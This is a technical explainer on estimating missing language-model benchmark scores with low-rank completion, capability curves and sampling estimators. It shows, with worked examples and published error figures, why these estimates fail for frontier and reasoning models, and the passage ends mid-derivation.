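# Why Score Imputation Fails for New Frontier Models and New Capabilities

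## How missing benchmark scores are filled in

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers, usually as a percentage. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, and no model has a score on all of them. Score imputation means estimating a missing score from existing ones. Some of the main methods come from recommender systems, which can, for example, use a viewer's film ratings and other people's ratings to predict how that viewer would rate another film.

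People impute scores partly to save money and partly because two models often have few benchmarks in common, which makes them hard to compare directly. The estimates are decent for models that resemble earlier ones, typically within about five points. Because of how the methods work, the estimates are less reliable for frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at the time of their release. These are also the models whose missing scores most people want.

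### The score matrix

Imputation starts from a score matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and scores in the cells. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built one from public documents. They began with a few well-known models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and read their release posts, technical reports and model cards (developers' summaries of what a model is and how it performed). Such documents usually list some competitors' scores too, so the researchers did the same for those competitors and continued until no new models turned up. They filled some of the remaining gaps from leaderboards.

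By May 2026 this had produced 4,493 scores across 188 models and 316 benchmarks, filling 7.6% of the cells. They then merged near-duplicate models and benchmarks, and dropped every model with fewer than 15 scores and every benchmark with fewer than 8 models. The matrix for their main experiments has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) filled.

Scores are missing partly because evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and developers choose which ones to report. Out of the hundreds of language benchmarks available, Alibaba reported results on 40 for Qwen3.5 and Moonshot AI reported results on 43 for Kimi K2.5. Many of the other gaps occur because the model is much older than the benchmark. The matrix includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, from January 2024, and AIME 2026, a set of 30 problems from a 2026 school mathematics competition, but hardly anyone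 has a reason to run that model on those problems. Newer models also tend to have scores on different benchmarks from older ones, so the old and new rows overlap less.

Popular models on popular benchmarks are therefore over-represented, whereas the standard mathematical guarantees for recovering a matrix with missing entries assume that the gaps are random. The table also stays sparse over time, because new benchmarks are added faster than anyone fills in their scores. The August 2026 edition has 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores, which fill about 4% of the cells. Its denser core of 129 models and 253 benchmarks is 15.0% full.

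The scores already in the table are also somewhat uncertain. A score depends on the harness, which is the software, prompts and tools used to run the model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points and that rerunning the same test can move it by 1 to 3. They keep one setting per model, usually the one its developer puts forward. They predict the score that would be publicly reported, which may differ from the result of a controlled rerun.

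### BenchPress: offsets and two factors

BenchPress is a low-rank completion method, in which a few hidden numbers per model and per benchmark account for every score. It has four steps.

BenchPress first applies the logit transform, which replaces a percentage $s$ with $\log(s/(100-s))$. A score of 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes about 2, and 95% becomes about 3. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 logits, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. The larger value for the second rise seems right because it removes ten of every eleven errors, compared with a fifth of the errors for the first. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 would give infinite logits, so BenchPress moves them slightly inward before the transform. It does not transform scores from the few benchmarks that use a rating instead of a percentage, such as Codeforces.

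Next, BenchPress standardizes each column by subtracting the average of the column's known values and dividing by their standard deviation. A value of 1 then means a model scored one standard deviation above the average tested model on that benchmark.

The third step is the fit. For model $m$ on benchmark $b$, the predicted standardized value is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

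Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all known values in the table, $\bar{x}_m$ is the average of the model's known values, and $\bar{x}_b$ is the average of the benchmark's. The first bracket is the model offset (how much better than average this model is), and the second is the benchmark offset. The last two terms are the correction. Each model has two hidden numbers, called factors, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$. Each benchmark also has two, and the products of the model's and benchmark's factors raise or lower the prediction for that pair.

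Standardizing sets every column's average to zero, so the benchmark offset and the overall average are also zero. The column average and spread that BenchPress set aside in the second step capture a benchmark's difficulty. Without the correction, if a model averages 1.2 standard deviations above the field on the benchmarks where it has scores, BenchPress predicts that it will be 1.2 standard deviations above the field on every other benchmark. If a model has only one known score, its offset is that standardized score.

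Nobody decides in advance what the two factors stand for. Alternating least squares starts from random values, holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large values pulls the correction toward zero, most strongly for models with few scores. BenchPress averages the results of ten random starts.

In the fourth step, it undoes the standardizing with the stored average and spread, then undoes the logit to turn the prediction back into a percentage.

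Two factors worked best, and adding more made the predictions of hidden scores worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also decomposed the completed table into its main directions. The strongest one orders models by general capability, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at the top and small models such as Llama 3.2 1B at the bottom, and all 133 benchmarks point the same way along it. The model offset in the formula above already captures much of this. The other direction separates kinds of task, with long-context and coding suites at one end and web search and competition mathematics at the other. It has little to do with general capability. For example, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks above GPT-5.5 on it.

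### A small example

A simplified example, without the factors and the standardizing, has two models and two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. Model A has scores on both benchmarks, but Model B has a score only on the easy one.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 logits (88%) | 0 logits (50%) |
| Model B | 3 logits (95%) | predicted: 1 logit (73%) |

B is 1 logit ahead of A on the easy benchmark, so the offsets also put it 1 logit ahead on the hard one, at 0 + 1 = 1, which is 73%. In raw percentages, B leads A by only 7 points on the easy benchmark, which puts it at 50% plus 7 points, or 57%, on the hard one. The choice of scale changes the estimate by 16 points here, and it matters most for strong models because they score near the ceiling of the easy tests.

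Standardizing also changes the prediction. Suppose past models' scores had a standard deviation of 2 logits on the hard benchmark and 1 on the easy one. B's lead of one standard deviation then becomes 2 logits on the hard benchmark, and the prediction rises to 88%. In effect, the old scores determine how large a lead on the easy benchmark becomes on the hard one. The factors then adjust the prediction for particular models. If B is relatively better at the kind of task in the easy benchmark, a correction of −0.5 logits would lower the original 73% to 62%.

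Predictions based on a measured score near the ceiling are sensitive to small errors in that score. If B had scored 96.3% on the easy benchmark instead of 95.3%, its logit would be about 3.25 and its predicted score on the hard benchmark would be about 78%. A one-point difference, which is within the noise of a repeat run, raises the prediction by nearly five points.

### How large the errors are

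To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's known scores, fitted the method to the remaining scores, and compared its predictions with the hidden ones. They repeated this over 30 random splits. They report the median absolute error, which is the middle value of the gaps, in score points, between predicted and true scores. They also report the median absolute percentage error, which divides each gap by the true score before taking the median. A 2-point miss is a 2.5% error if the true score is 80, but a 50% error if it is 4.

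BenchPress had a median absolute error of 4.6 points (4.4 on the August 2026 matrix) and a median percentage error of 7.8%. Guessing each benchmark's average (in logits) missed by 10.0 points, more than twice as much. On a matrix from HELM, a large public evaluation project, BenchPress missed by 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median. The error is smaller on HELM partly because its scores are easier to predict, so an error in points means little without the naive guess's error for comparison.

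The two researchers compared seven ways of transforming the scores and twelve ways of predicting them, and the best ones performed similarly. The same algorithm on raw percentages had a median percentage error of 8.3%, so the logit transform reduces the error by only half a percentage point on typical hidden cells. It helps much more for models near the ceiling, like the one in the example above. Some methods based on regressions between pairs of benchmarks or models were as accurate as BenchPress, but they left roughly a sixth to a quarter of the cells blank for lack of overlapping scores.

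The median error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Half of the predictions miss by more than 4.6 points, and some miss by much more. The study's best prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time, were about 27 points wide. Predictions this imprecise may be fine for choosing which of two models to try first, but they're a poor basis for deciding whether a model has passed a safety threshold.

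### One curve per benchmark

A different family of methods starts from the shape of a benchmark's scores. Very weak models all score near zero, very strong ones all score near 100%, and in between the score climbs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this climb with a logistic curve, the S-shaped function that reverses the logit:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

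$C_m$ is the model's overall capability, expressed as a single number, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model scores 50% when the two are equal. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. With a steep slope, scores go from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. A shallow slope spreads the rise over a wider range, so the benchmark can be used to distinguish models across more of the scale.

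This equation underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a widely cited measure of general capability from the research organization Epoch AI. The index exists mainly to compare models that share few or no benchmarks, but it can also be used to estimate missing scores. Anyone with a model's value for $C$ can read its expected score off each benchmark's curve, and Epoch AI publishes a chart for this. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a value for $C$.

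Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about 19% of the table. They chose the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The data don't determine the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all the slopes while halving all the capabilities and difficulties. So they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, and measured the rest against it.

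The live index uses a newer fit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes it as treating each score as a random draw around an expected value, with the most scatter around 50% and progressively less toward 0% and 100%. Epoch AI sets the arbitrary scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In one edition of its table, GPT-4 is at 126.2 and Claude Fable 5 is at 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. That interval is about a third as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the uncertainty carries over to any score estimated from the curves.

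The two approaches are similar. Taking the logit of both sides of the ECI equation gives $\alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$. BenchPress without its factors has the same form, with the column's spread in place of $\alpha$ and the model offset in place of $C$. In the small example, a slope of 1 for both benchmarks gives B its 73%, and a slope of 2 for the hard one gives 88%.

BenchPress and the ECI fit compute $C$ differently. BenchPress averages the model's standardized scores, which is misleading when only strong models have scores on a benchmark. An average score on that benchmark standardizes to 0, just as it does on a benchmark where half the models are weak, so a strong model with results mostly on new benchmarks can look ordinary. The two factors can correct some of this. The ECI fit addresses the problem more directly by estimating all capabilities and difficulties together, using models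 with results on several benchmarks to infer which benchmarks are harder.

A single number, however, cannot show which kinds of tasks a model is relatively good at. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models score higher than their curve predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes, and lower than it predicts on GeoBench, a benchmark that relies on images. Some Gemini models show the reverse pattern. Extra factors like those in BenchPress are meant to capture such differences.

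### Interpolation and extrapolation

Both approaches assume that the patterns among past models also hold for the new one. They use already tested models to estimate how scores on an easy benchmark translate to scores on a hard one, the slope of a curve, and which kinds of task have correlated scores. The new model contributes only its seed scores, the few results measured for it.

The assumption is safer when the new model lies between models with known results than when it lies beyond them. Suppose a third model in the small example scores 4 logits on the easy benchmark and 2 on the hard one. B then lies between two models with known results on both, and its predicted 1 logit on the hard benchmark is an interpolation. Without the third model, the calculation still gives 73%, but it is an extrapolation because A is the strongest model with known results on both. There are no hard-benchmark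 results from models that score above 2 logits on the easy one, so the trend may or may not continue.

Hiding random cells mostly tests interpolation. When BenchPress predicts a hidden score of GPT-5.5, the table still contains half of that model's other scores, along with those of Claude Opus 4.7 and other rivals released around the same time. The 4.6-point figure therefore applies to gaps in a table that already includes the model and its contemporaries. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also ran a harder test on 27 models, using only earlier releases and a few seed scores to make the predictions. They warn that BenchPress is unreliable for a model whose pattern of strengths is not close to any other model's in the table.

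The assumption breaks for a model stronger than any in the data, like B once the third model is gone. It also breaks for new kinds of models, such as reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. If the new training helps much more with mathematics than with factual recall, the old relationship between scores on those benchmarks no longer holds, even for a model of middling overall strength.

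The last case is a sudden jump on a benchmark where every earlier model scored close to zero. Those earlier scores contain almost no information about where scores will start to rise or how steeply. On a test of 100 questions, a model with one right answer and a model with three are 1.1 logits apart, which is more than the gap between A and B, and the difference may be luck. Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the results there lie on the flat part of the curve.

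## Models stronger than any in the data

A new frontier model is often more capable than every model already in the score matrix, and low-rank completion can misplace it for two reasons. The penalty on large hidden numbers pulls its estimate toward the average of the older models, and standardization compares it with a different group of models on each benchmark. Both errors occur even when every score fits the assumed pattern exactly, with no noise or unusual strengths, so their size can be calculated by hand.

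Researchers have also hidden the strongest models' scores and tried to predict them from weaker models' scores. Many methods had errors three to five times as large as on ordinary models. Most of the methods that held up best used the new model's own answers directly.

### The pull toward the average

Suppose a single factor $u$ describes general capability, with the average past model at 0. Each benchmark $b$ has a loading $v_b$, which sets how much its score rises with the factor. A new model has $k$ seed scores $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and the method estimates its factor by minimizing

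$$\sum_{b=1}^{k}(x_b - u\,v_b)^2 + \lambda u^2$$

The sum is smallest when the factor fits the seed scores, and the penalty $\lambda$ makes large values costly. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat{u} = \frac{\sum_b v_b x_b}{\sum_b v_b^2 + \lambda}$$

If the seed scores contain no noise and every loading is 1, each $x_b$ equals the true factor $u^*$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat{u} = \frac{k}{k+\lambda}\,u^*$$

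The table applies this to a model whose true factor is 3 logits, on a benchmark hard enough that its true score is 50%.

| Seed scores | Share of the factor kept, λ = 0.1 | Share kept, λ = 1 | Estimated factor, λ = 1 | Predicted score, λ = 1 (truth: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 1.5 | 18% |
| 2 | 95% | 67% | 2.0 | 27% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% | 2.7 | 43% |

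The loss is proportional to the factor, so a model at the average loses nothing and a model at 3 loses three times as much as a model at 1. The loss also shrinks as a model gets more scores, which puts new models at a disadvantage. With λ = 1, an older model at 2.2 with 40 known scores keeps 98% of its factor and comes out at 2.15. The new model at 3 with two seed scores comes out at 2.0, so the estimates rank the weaker model higher.

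The penalty is there because seed scores are noisy, and without it one lucky result could give a model an extreme factor. It amounts to assuming that capabilities follow a bell curve around the average past model, with λ equal to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of that curve. That is a sensible starting guess for a model picked at random from the table, but developers usually release frontier models because they beat earlier ones, so the average past model is the wrong starting point for them. Pulling estimates toward the most recent top models instead would remove much of the bias, though it would overrate a new release that disappoints.

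BenchPress avoids most of this problem because Zeng and Papailiopoulos penalize only the two factors. They tried penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and chose 0.1. The model offset, which captures most of the general capability, is an unpenalized average, so the penalty mainly shrinks the estimates of a model's particular strengths. That shrinkage can be larger than the table suggests, because loadings are often below 1. With five seed scores and loadings of 0.3, the squared loadings sum to 0.45, and the estimate keeps 0.45/0.55, or 82%, of the true factor. Methods that penalize general capability itself, including the ECI fit by Ho and colleagues, are subject to the full effect, although their penalty is mild.

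### A different comparison group on each benchmark

Standardization causes a separate error that directly affects the model offset. Suppose five older models have abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model's logit on either of two benchmarks equals its ability. Evaluators ran all five on the old benchmark but only the two strongest on the new one. A new model with an ability of 3 has a score on the new benchmark, and the task is to predict its score on the old one.

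| | Old benchmark (logits) | New benchmark (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, ability −2 | −2 | |
| Older model, ability −1 | −1 | |
| Older model, ability 0 | 0 | |
| Older model, ability 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Older model, ability 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New model, ability 3 | to be predicted (truth: 3) | 3 |
| Average of known scores | 0 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.82 |

On the new benchmark, the new model is one logit, or 1.22 standard deviations, above the average. With a single seed score, the offset formula predicts that the model is also 1.22 standard deviations above the average on the old benchmark, which is 1.22 × 1.41 = 1.73 logits, or 85%. The true value is 3 logits, or 95%. The older model with an ability of 2 scored 88% on the old benchmark, so the prediction ranks the new model below a model that it beat by one logit on the new benchmark.

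However far ahead the new model is, its predicted score would not exceed the best older model's 88%. In a column with $n$ known scores, no score can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the average, because an outlier raises the average and widens the spread. With three scores the limit is 1.41, which corresponds to 2 logits on the old benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos require at least eight scores per column, which raises the limit to 2.65.

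All of this follows from the offsets alone, but BenchPress also has a two-factor correction. The correction can't help a model with only one seed score, because the offset reproduces that score exactly and the penalty holds the factors at zero when they have nothing left to fit. With two or more seed scores, especially on a mix of old and new benchmarks, the factors may correct part of the error by capturing the tendency of strong older models to stand further above the average on old benchmarks than on new ones.

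The size and direction of the error depend on how many models there are. Suppose 41 older models have abilities spaced evenly from −2 to 2, and the eleven with abilities of 1 or more took the new benchmark. The same calculation then predicts 3.17 logits for the new model, or 96%, which is slightly too high. The prediction is close because two effects nearly cancel. Only strong models contribute to the average on the new benchmark, which makes the new model's lead look small, but their abilities are also close together, so a given lead equals more standard deviations. The effects don't cancel for a new model with an ability of 1.5, in the middle of the strong group. It gets a standardized score of 0 on the new benchmark, so its predicted score on the old benchmark is 50%, when the true score is 82%.

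The ECI fit does better on the five-model example. It estimates abilities and difficulties together, which gives an ability of 3, minus the reduction from the penalty. This works only if the benchmark's curve keeps its shape above the tested range. For the offset method, the simplest remedy is to run the new model on at least one benchmark that most older models also have scores on.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

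The most thorough experiments on models stronger than any in the data concern query-efficient evaluation, a task related to score imputation. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from score completion. In query-efficient evaluation, the new model has answered some of a benchmark's questions, and the aim is to predict its score on all of them. In score completion, which is the task of filling an empty cell in a score matrix, the model has answered none of the questions, and its score has to be predicted from its results elsewhere.

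Scoring a few of a model's answers can estimate its full score more accurately than imputation. On 18 HELM tasks with 93 models, Helm and colleagues found that the mean score on eight of a model's answers to a task differed from its full score on that task by 9.2 points on average. Low-rank completion, with half of the task scores available, was off by 10.5 points. In a second collection of 16 tasks and 45 models, the errors were 8.1 and 9.6 points, respectively. These tests did not separately evaluate models stronger than any in the data.

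*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a benchmark score from a few of the benchmark's questions. It used 19 benchmarks where each answer is right or wrong. Six came from HELM's Lite edition, five from GLUE (an older set of language-understanding tests) and seven from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. The last was ImageNet, an image-recognition test with 50,000 pictures. Each benchmark had complete results for between 83 and 448 models.

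In each trial, the method could use the source models' answers to every question but the target models' answers to only 50 questions. For the interpolation test, Zhang and colleagues picked 75% of the models at random as sources and used the rest as targets. For the extrapolation test, they ranked the models by their full score, used the weakest 50% as sources and the strongest 30% as targets, and left out the middle 20%. They ran each test 100 times and measured the average absolute gap between the predicted and true scores.

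The simplest method takes 50 random questions and reports the share that the model answered correctly. Most of the others learn something from the source models:

- Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, learns how a source model's results on the sampled questions relate to its full score. One version uses a single random sample. Another tries 10,000 samples and keeps the one that predicts best within the source models.
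- Lasso and a method that the study calls Double-Optimize choose the questions and the weights together.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) treats the table of models and questions as low-rank and fills in the missing answers. It is the closest relative of BenchPress in the comparison.
- Anchor Points groups questions that the source models tend to get right or wrong together and asks one question from each group. One version weights each answer by the size of its group, and another fits a regression.
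- P-IRT uses item response theory, which gives each question its own S-shaped curve and each model an ability. GP-IRT averages its estimate with the weighted Anchor Points one.
- Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) starts from the random sample and adjusts it with predictions.

The average errors, in points, were:

| Method | Interpolation, 50 questions | Extrapolation, 50 questions | Interpolation, 200 questions | Extrapolation, 200 questions |
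|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression, best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Ridge regression, one random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Double-Optimize | 3.0 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 14.6 |
| PCA | 3.7 | 14.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
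| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The best method for interpolation, ridge regression on the best of 10,000 samples, cut the error of plain random sampling by 42%. In the extrapolation test, ridge regression's error rose from 2.7 points to 12.8, and it did worse than plain random sampling on all 19 benchmarks. PCA's error rose from 3.7 to 14.9. The error of plain random sampling barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.6, because it uses no data from other models. This is about what theory predicts, since a model that gets 80% of questions right has a standard error of 5.7 points on 50 random questions, which means an average miss of about 4.5.

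Methods that learn a regression or a low-rank pattern from weak models and use it to produce the whole estimate had errors of 8 to 17 points, compared with 4 to 6 points for methods that average the new model's own answers or fit a curve to each question. The curve methods probably did better because item response theory puts no upper limit on ability. A model that answers nearly every sampled question correctly gets an ability estimate above those of all the source models, and the curves then raise its predicted chance of answering the remaining questions correctly.

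A milder test gave similar results. *ZipBench* (2026), which introduces a method for compressing benchmarks, also sorted models by accuracy, but built each compressed benchmark from a band covering 75% of them and tested it on the rest. When the targets were stronger than the models in the band, ZipBench's own method was off by 3.2 points on average, compared with 3.0 when they were weaker. On the stronger targets, tinyBenchmarks, the package that introduced P-IRT and GP-IRT, was off by 3.9 points, while a linear regression method called SparseEval-Linear was off by 27.6. So extrapolation doesn't cause large errors in every method, though the distance was smaller in this test because the source models reached right up to the targets, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed a fifth of the models from the middle.

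### Why more questions do not repair a regression

When the sample grew from 50 questions to 200, the error of plain random sampling on strong models fell from 4.6 points to 2.0, roughly the halving that theory predicts for four times as much data. Both ridge regressions still had an error of 11.1 points. Their error had been about three times that of plain sampling, and with more data it was more than five times. Noise shrinks as the sample grows, so an error that persists must be mostly bias, which comes from what the regression learned from the weak models.

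The ridge formula shows one source of this bias. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, write the fitted weights as

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{X} + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{X}^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ has a row for each source model and a column for each sampled question, and $\mathbf{y}$ holds the source models' full scores. If every source model got a question wrong, its column is all zeros, and the formula gives it a weight of exactly zero. The new model's answer to that question then has no effect on its predicted score. A model that is stronger than all the sources earns much of its lead on exactly these questions.

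Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. The source models differ on 600 of them, and none answers any of the other 400 correctly. A new model gets all 600 right and 300 of the hard 400, for a true score of 90%. In a representative sample of 50 questions, it answers 15 of the 20 hard ones and all 30 of the others, so plain sampling gives 90%. The regression predicts about 60%, because it gives the hard questions no weight and was fit only to models whose full scores came entirely from the other 600. Increasing the representative sample to 200 questions leaves the prediction at about 60%.

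Real benchmarks don't divide this neatly, and the penalty also adds some pull toward the source models' average. PCA has a related weakness. The version Zhang and colleagues used fills every missing answer with that question's average among the known results, fits a low-rank pattern, refills the gaps from the pattern, and repeats until little changes. A strong model therefore starts with weak models' averages for all but 50 of its answers. With more questions, PCA's error fell from 14.9 points to 9.3, but that's still more than four times the error of plain sampling.

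### Correcting predictions with the model's own answers

AIPW also makes predictions from the source models, but it uses them only to adjust the new model's sampled score. For each target model it fits a separate ridge regression across the sampled questions, which predicts whether this model gets a question right from how the source models did on it. The regression then gives a predicted result $\hat{s}_z$ for every question $z$. With $N$ questions in the benchmark, $n$ of them in the sample $C$, and $\bar{s}_C$ as the share of sampled questions that the model answered correctly, the estimate is

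$$h = \bar{s}_C + \frac{N-n}{N}\left(\frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{z \notin C}\hat{s}_z - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in C}\hat{s}_z\right)$$

The bracket is the average prediction for questions outside the sample minus the average prediction for those inside it. It estimates how much harder or easier the sample is than the rest of the benchmark.

For example, suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 50 questions sampled from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts 44% on the sampled questions and 40% on the others, so the sample is about 4 points easier than the rest. The estimate is 80 − 0.95 × 4 = 76.2%. The regression's predictions are far too low overall, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because lowering them all by another 10 points would leave the difference between the two averages unchanged.

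AIPW is therefore a consistent estimator, meaning that it approaches the true score as the sample grows, however bad the predictions are. Good predictions only reduce its variance, by at most a fraction $\rho^2/(1+n/N)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and actual results across questions. On a large benchmark, a correlation of 0.5 removes up to a quarter of the variance, which reduces the typical error by up to about 13%.

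The measured savings were about that size. AIPW's average error rose only from 3.3 points in interpolation to 4.0 in extrapolation, where it beat plain random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. But its advantage over plain sampling shrank from 30% to 13%. With 200 questions, the advantage on strong models was only 2%, partly because several of the benchmarks have just a few hundred questions, so a sample of 200 covers much of them.

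Adding questions often reduces error more than using a more sophisticated estimator. On strong models, plain sampling with 100 questions missed by 3.1 points, while AIPW with 50 missed by 4.0. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that plain sampling with twice the data beats every other method holds for strong models. They also apply it to interpolation, but their averages don't support that. There, ridge regression on the best of 10,000 samples missed by 2.7 points with 50 questions, and plain sampling missed by 3.3 with 100.

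*CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also supports the correction. It combined low-rank completion with the same kind of correction. The study hid a share of each target model's results on five benchmarks, filled them in by completion, and then added the average difference between the model's real results and the predictions for those same questions. To avoid biasing the correction, it made each of these predictions without using the result it was compared with. The resulting 90% confidence intervals contained the true score close to 90% of the time. Using the filled-in values without the correction gave intervals that did not, and sometimes produced larger errors than ignoring the other models.

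Fisch and colleagues also varied which older models the completion could use, with half of each target's results available. Randomly chosen older models reduced the noise most. The lowest-scoring ones reduced it only slightly, but the intervals stayed accurate. This matches the AIPW result. If the available models are all weaker than the target, the corrected estimate loses precision but doesn't become biased.

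*BayesAME* (2026) describes a Bayesian version of AIPW that matched or beat the original on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU.

None of these corrections can estimate a score on a benchmark the model hasn't been run on, because they all need some of its answers on that benchmark. Seed scores from other benchmarks can show how capable the model is in general, but not that the prediction for one particular benchmark is 15 points too low. Detecting that error requires running at least part of the benchmark, and then plain sampling already gives a decent estimate of the score.

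### Similarity to earlier models

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a method's error depends on how closely the target resembles the sources. For a target and a source model, they took the share of questions on which both were right or both were wrong, $c_{obs}$, and the share expected by chance given the two accuracies, $c_{exp}$. The similarity is

$$\frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

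averaged over all the source models. It is 1 if the two models always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

A model much stronger than the sources can't score high on this similarity measure. Suppose the new model gets 90% of questions right and an older one gets 60%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The two must differ on at least 30% of the questions, so they agree on at most 70%, and their similarity is at most (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. Two models that both get 60% right can reach 1. Low similarity therefore partly reflects a gap in capability, although it can also occur when a model fails on different questions from its peers.

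Zhang and colleagues divided each error by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's true accuracy, before comparing it with similarity, because scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate from a sample. After this adjustment, nearly every method had larger errors on less similar models, with plain random sampling the exception. For ridge regression on one random sample, the correlation was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, though a correlation of −0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation in errors. The pattern is consistent across methods and benchmarks, but similarity is far from a precise way to predict the error for any single model.

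On ImageNet, ridge regression more than halved the error of plain sampling when the source models covered the full range of accuracy. When the sources were all below 80% accuracy, it still helped for targets near that limit, and its error grew gradually as targets rose above it. AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than plain sampling with 100, but plain sampling was better for the least similar models.

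### How far this carries over to empty cells

The extrapolation test is probably harder than predicting scores for a typical new release. It predicts the top 30% of models from the bottom half, while a real score matrix normally includes last month's frontier models. Most of the models are also openly available ones from before 2025 or older language and image classifiers, far below the current frontier. The regressions work on right and wrong answers within one benchmark, without the logit transform or offsets that BenchPress uses. The jump from 2.7 points to 12.8 is therefore a poor estimate of BenchPress's error on a particular new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that stronger models were easier to predict than weaker ones. However, the methods in these tests had 50 answers from the benchmark they were predicting, which score completion never has.

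If imputed scores for stronger models were always too low, a reader could treat them as lower bounds, but the published errors don't show whether they are. Zhang and colleagues report the absolute gap between predicted and true scores, so a prediction 12 points too low counts the same as one 12 points too high. The ZipBench errors are also absolute.

These mechanisms mostly, but not always, make predicted scores too low. The penalty on factors lowers the predictions for strong models. Standardization can err in either direction, as the two versions of the example show. Ridge regression gives zero weight to questions that no source model answered correctly, which lowers the prediction. But it tends to give large weights to questions that only the best few source models got right, because those questions separate the strong source models from the rest. A new model that gets many of them right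 gets the benefit of all those weights at once, so its predicted score can exceed its true one. An imputed score for a model above the old range therefore isn't a safe lower bound. Zhang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could rerun the extrapolation test and record the sign of each error.

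## New kinds of model, such as reasoning models

Imputation can also fail for a model whose overall ability is well within the range of earlier models, if its training made it good at different things. The clearest case is reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning training can help far more with mathematics than with factual recall, and the score matrix had no rows that showed this before that date.

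### A factor that never varied

Suppose the matrix has four older models, one knowledge benchmark and one mathematics benchmark, and each model's mathematics score is exactly 1 logit below its knowledge score.

| | Knowledge (logits) | Mathematics (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Older model 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Older model 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Older model 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reasoning model | 1 (73%) | to be predicted (truth: 3, or 95%) |

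The line "mathematics = knowledge − 1" fits the older models perfectly, but for the reasoning model it predicts 1 − 1 = 0, or 50%, which is 45 percentage points too low. The reasoning model's knowledge score isn't unusual, since older model 3 has the same score. The line has no errors on the older models, so a prediction interval based on those errors would have zero width and would not indicate the mistake.

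To see where the information went, write the logit of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

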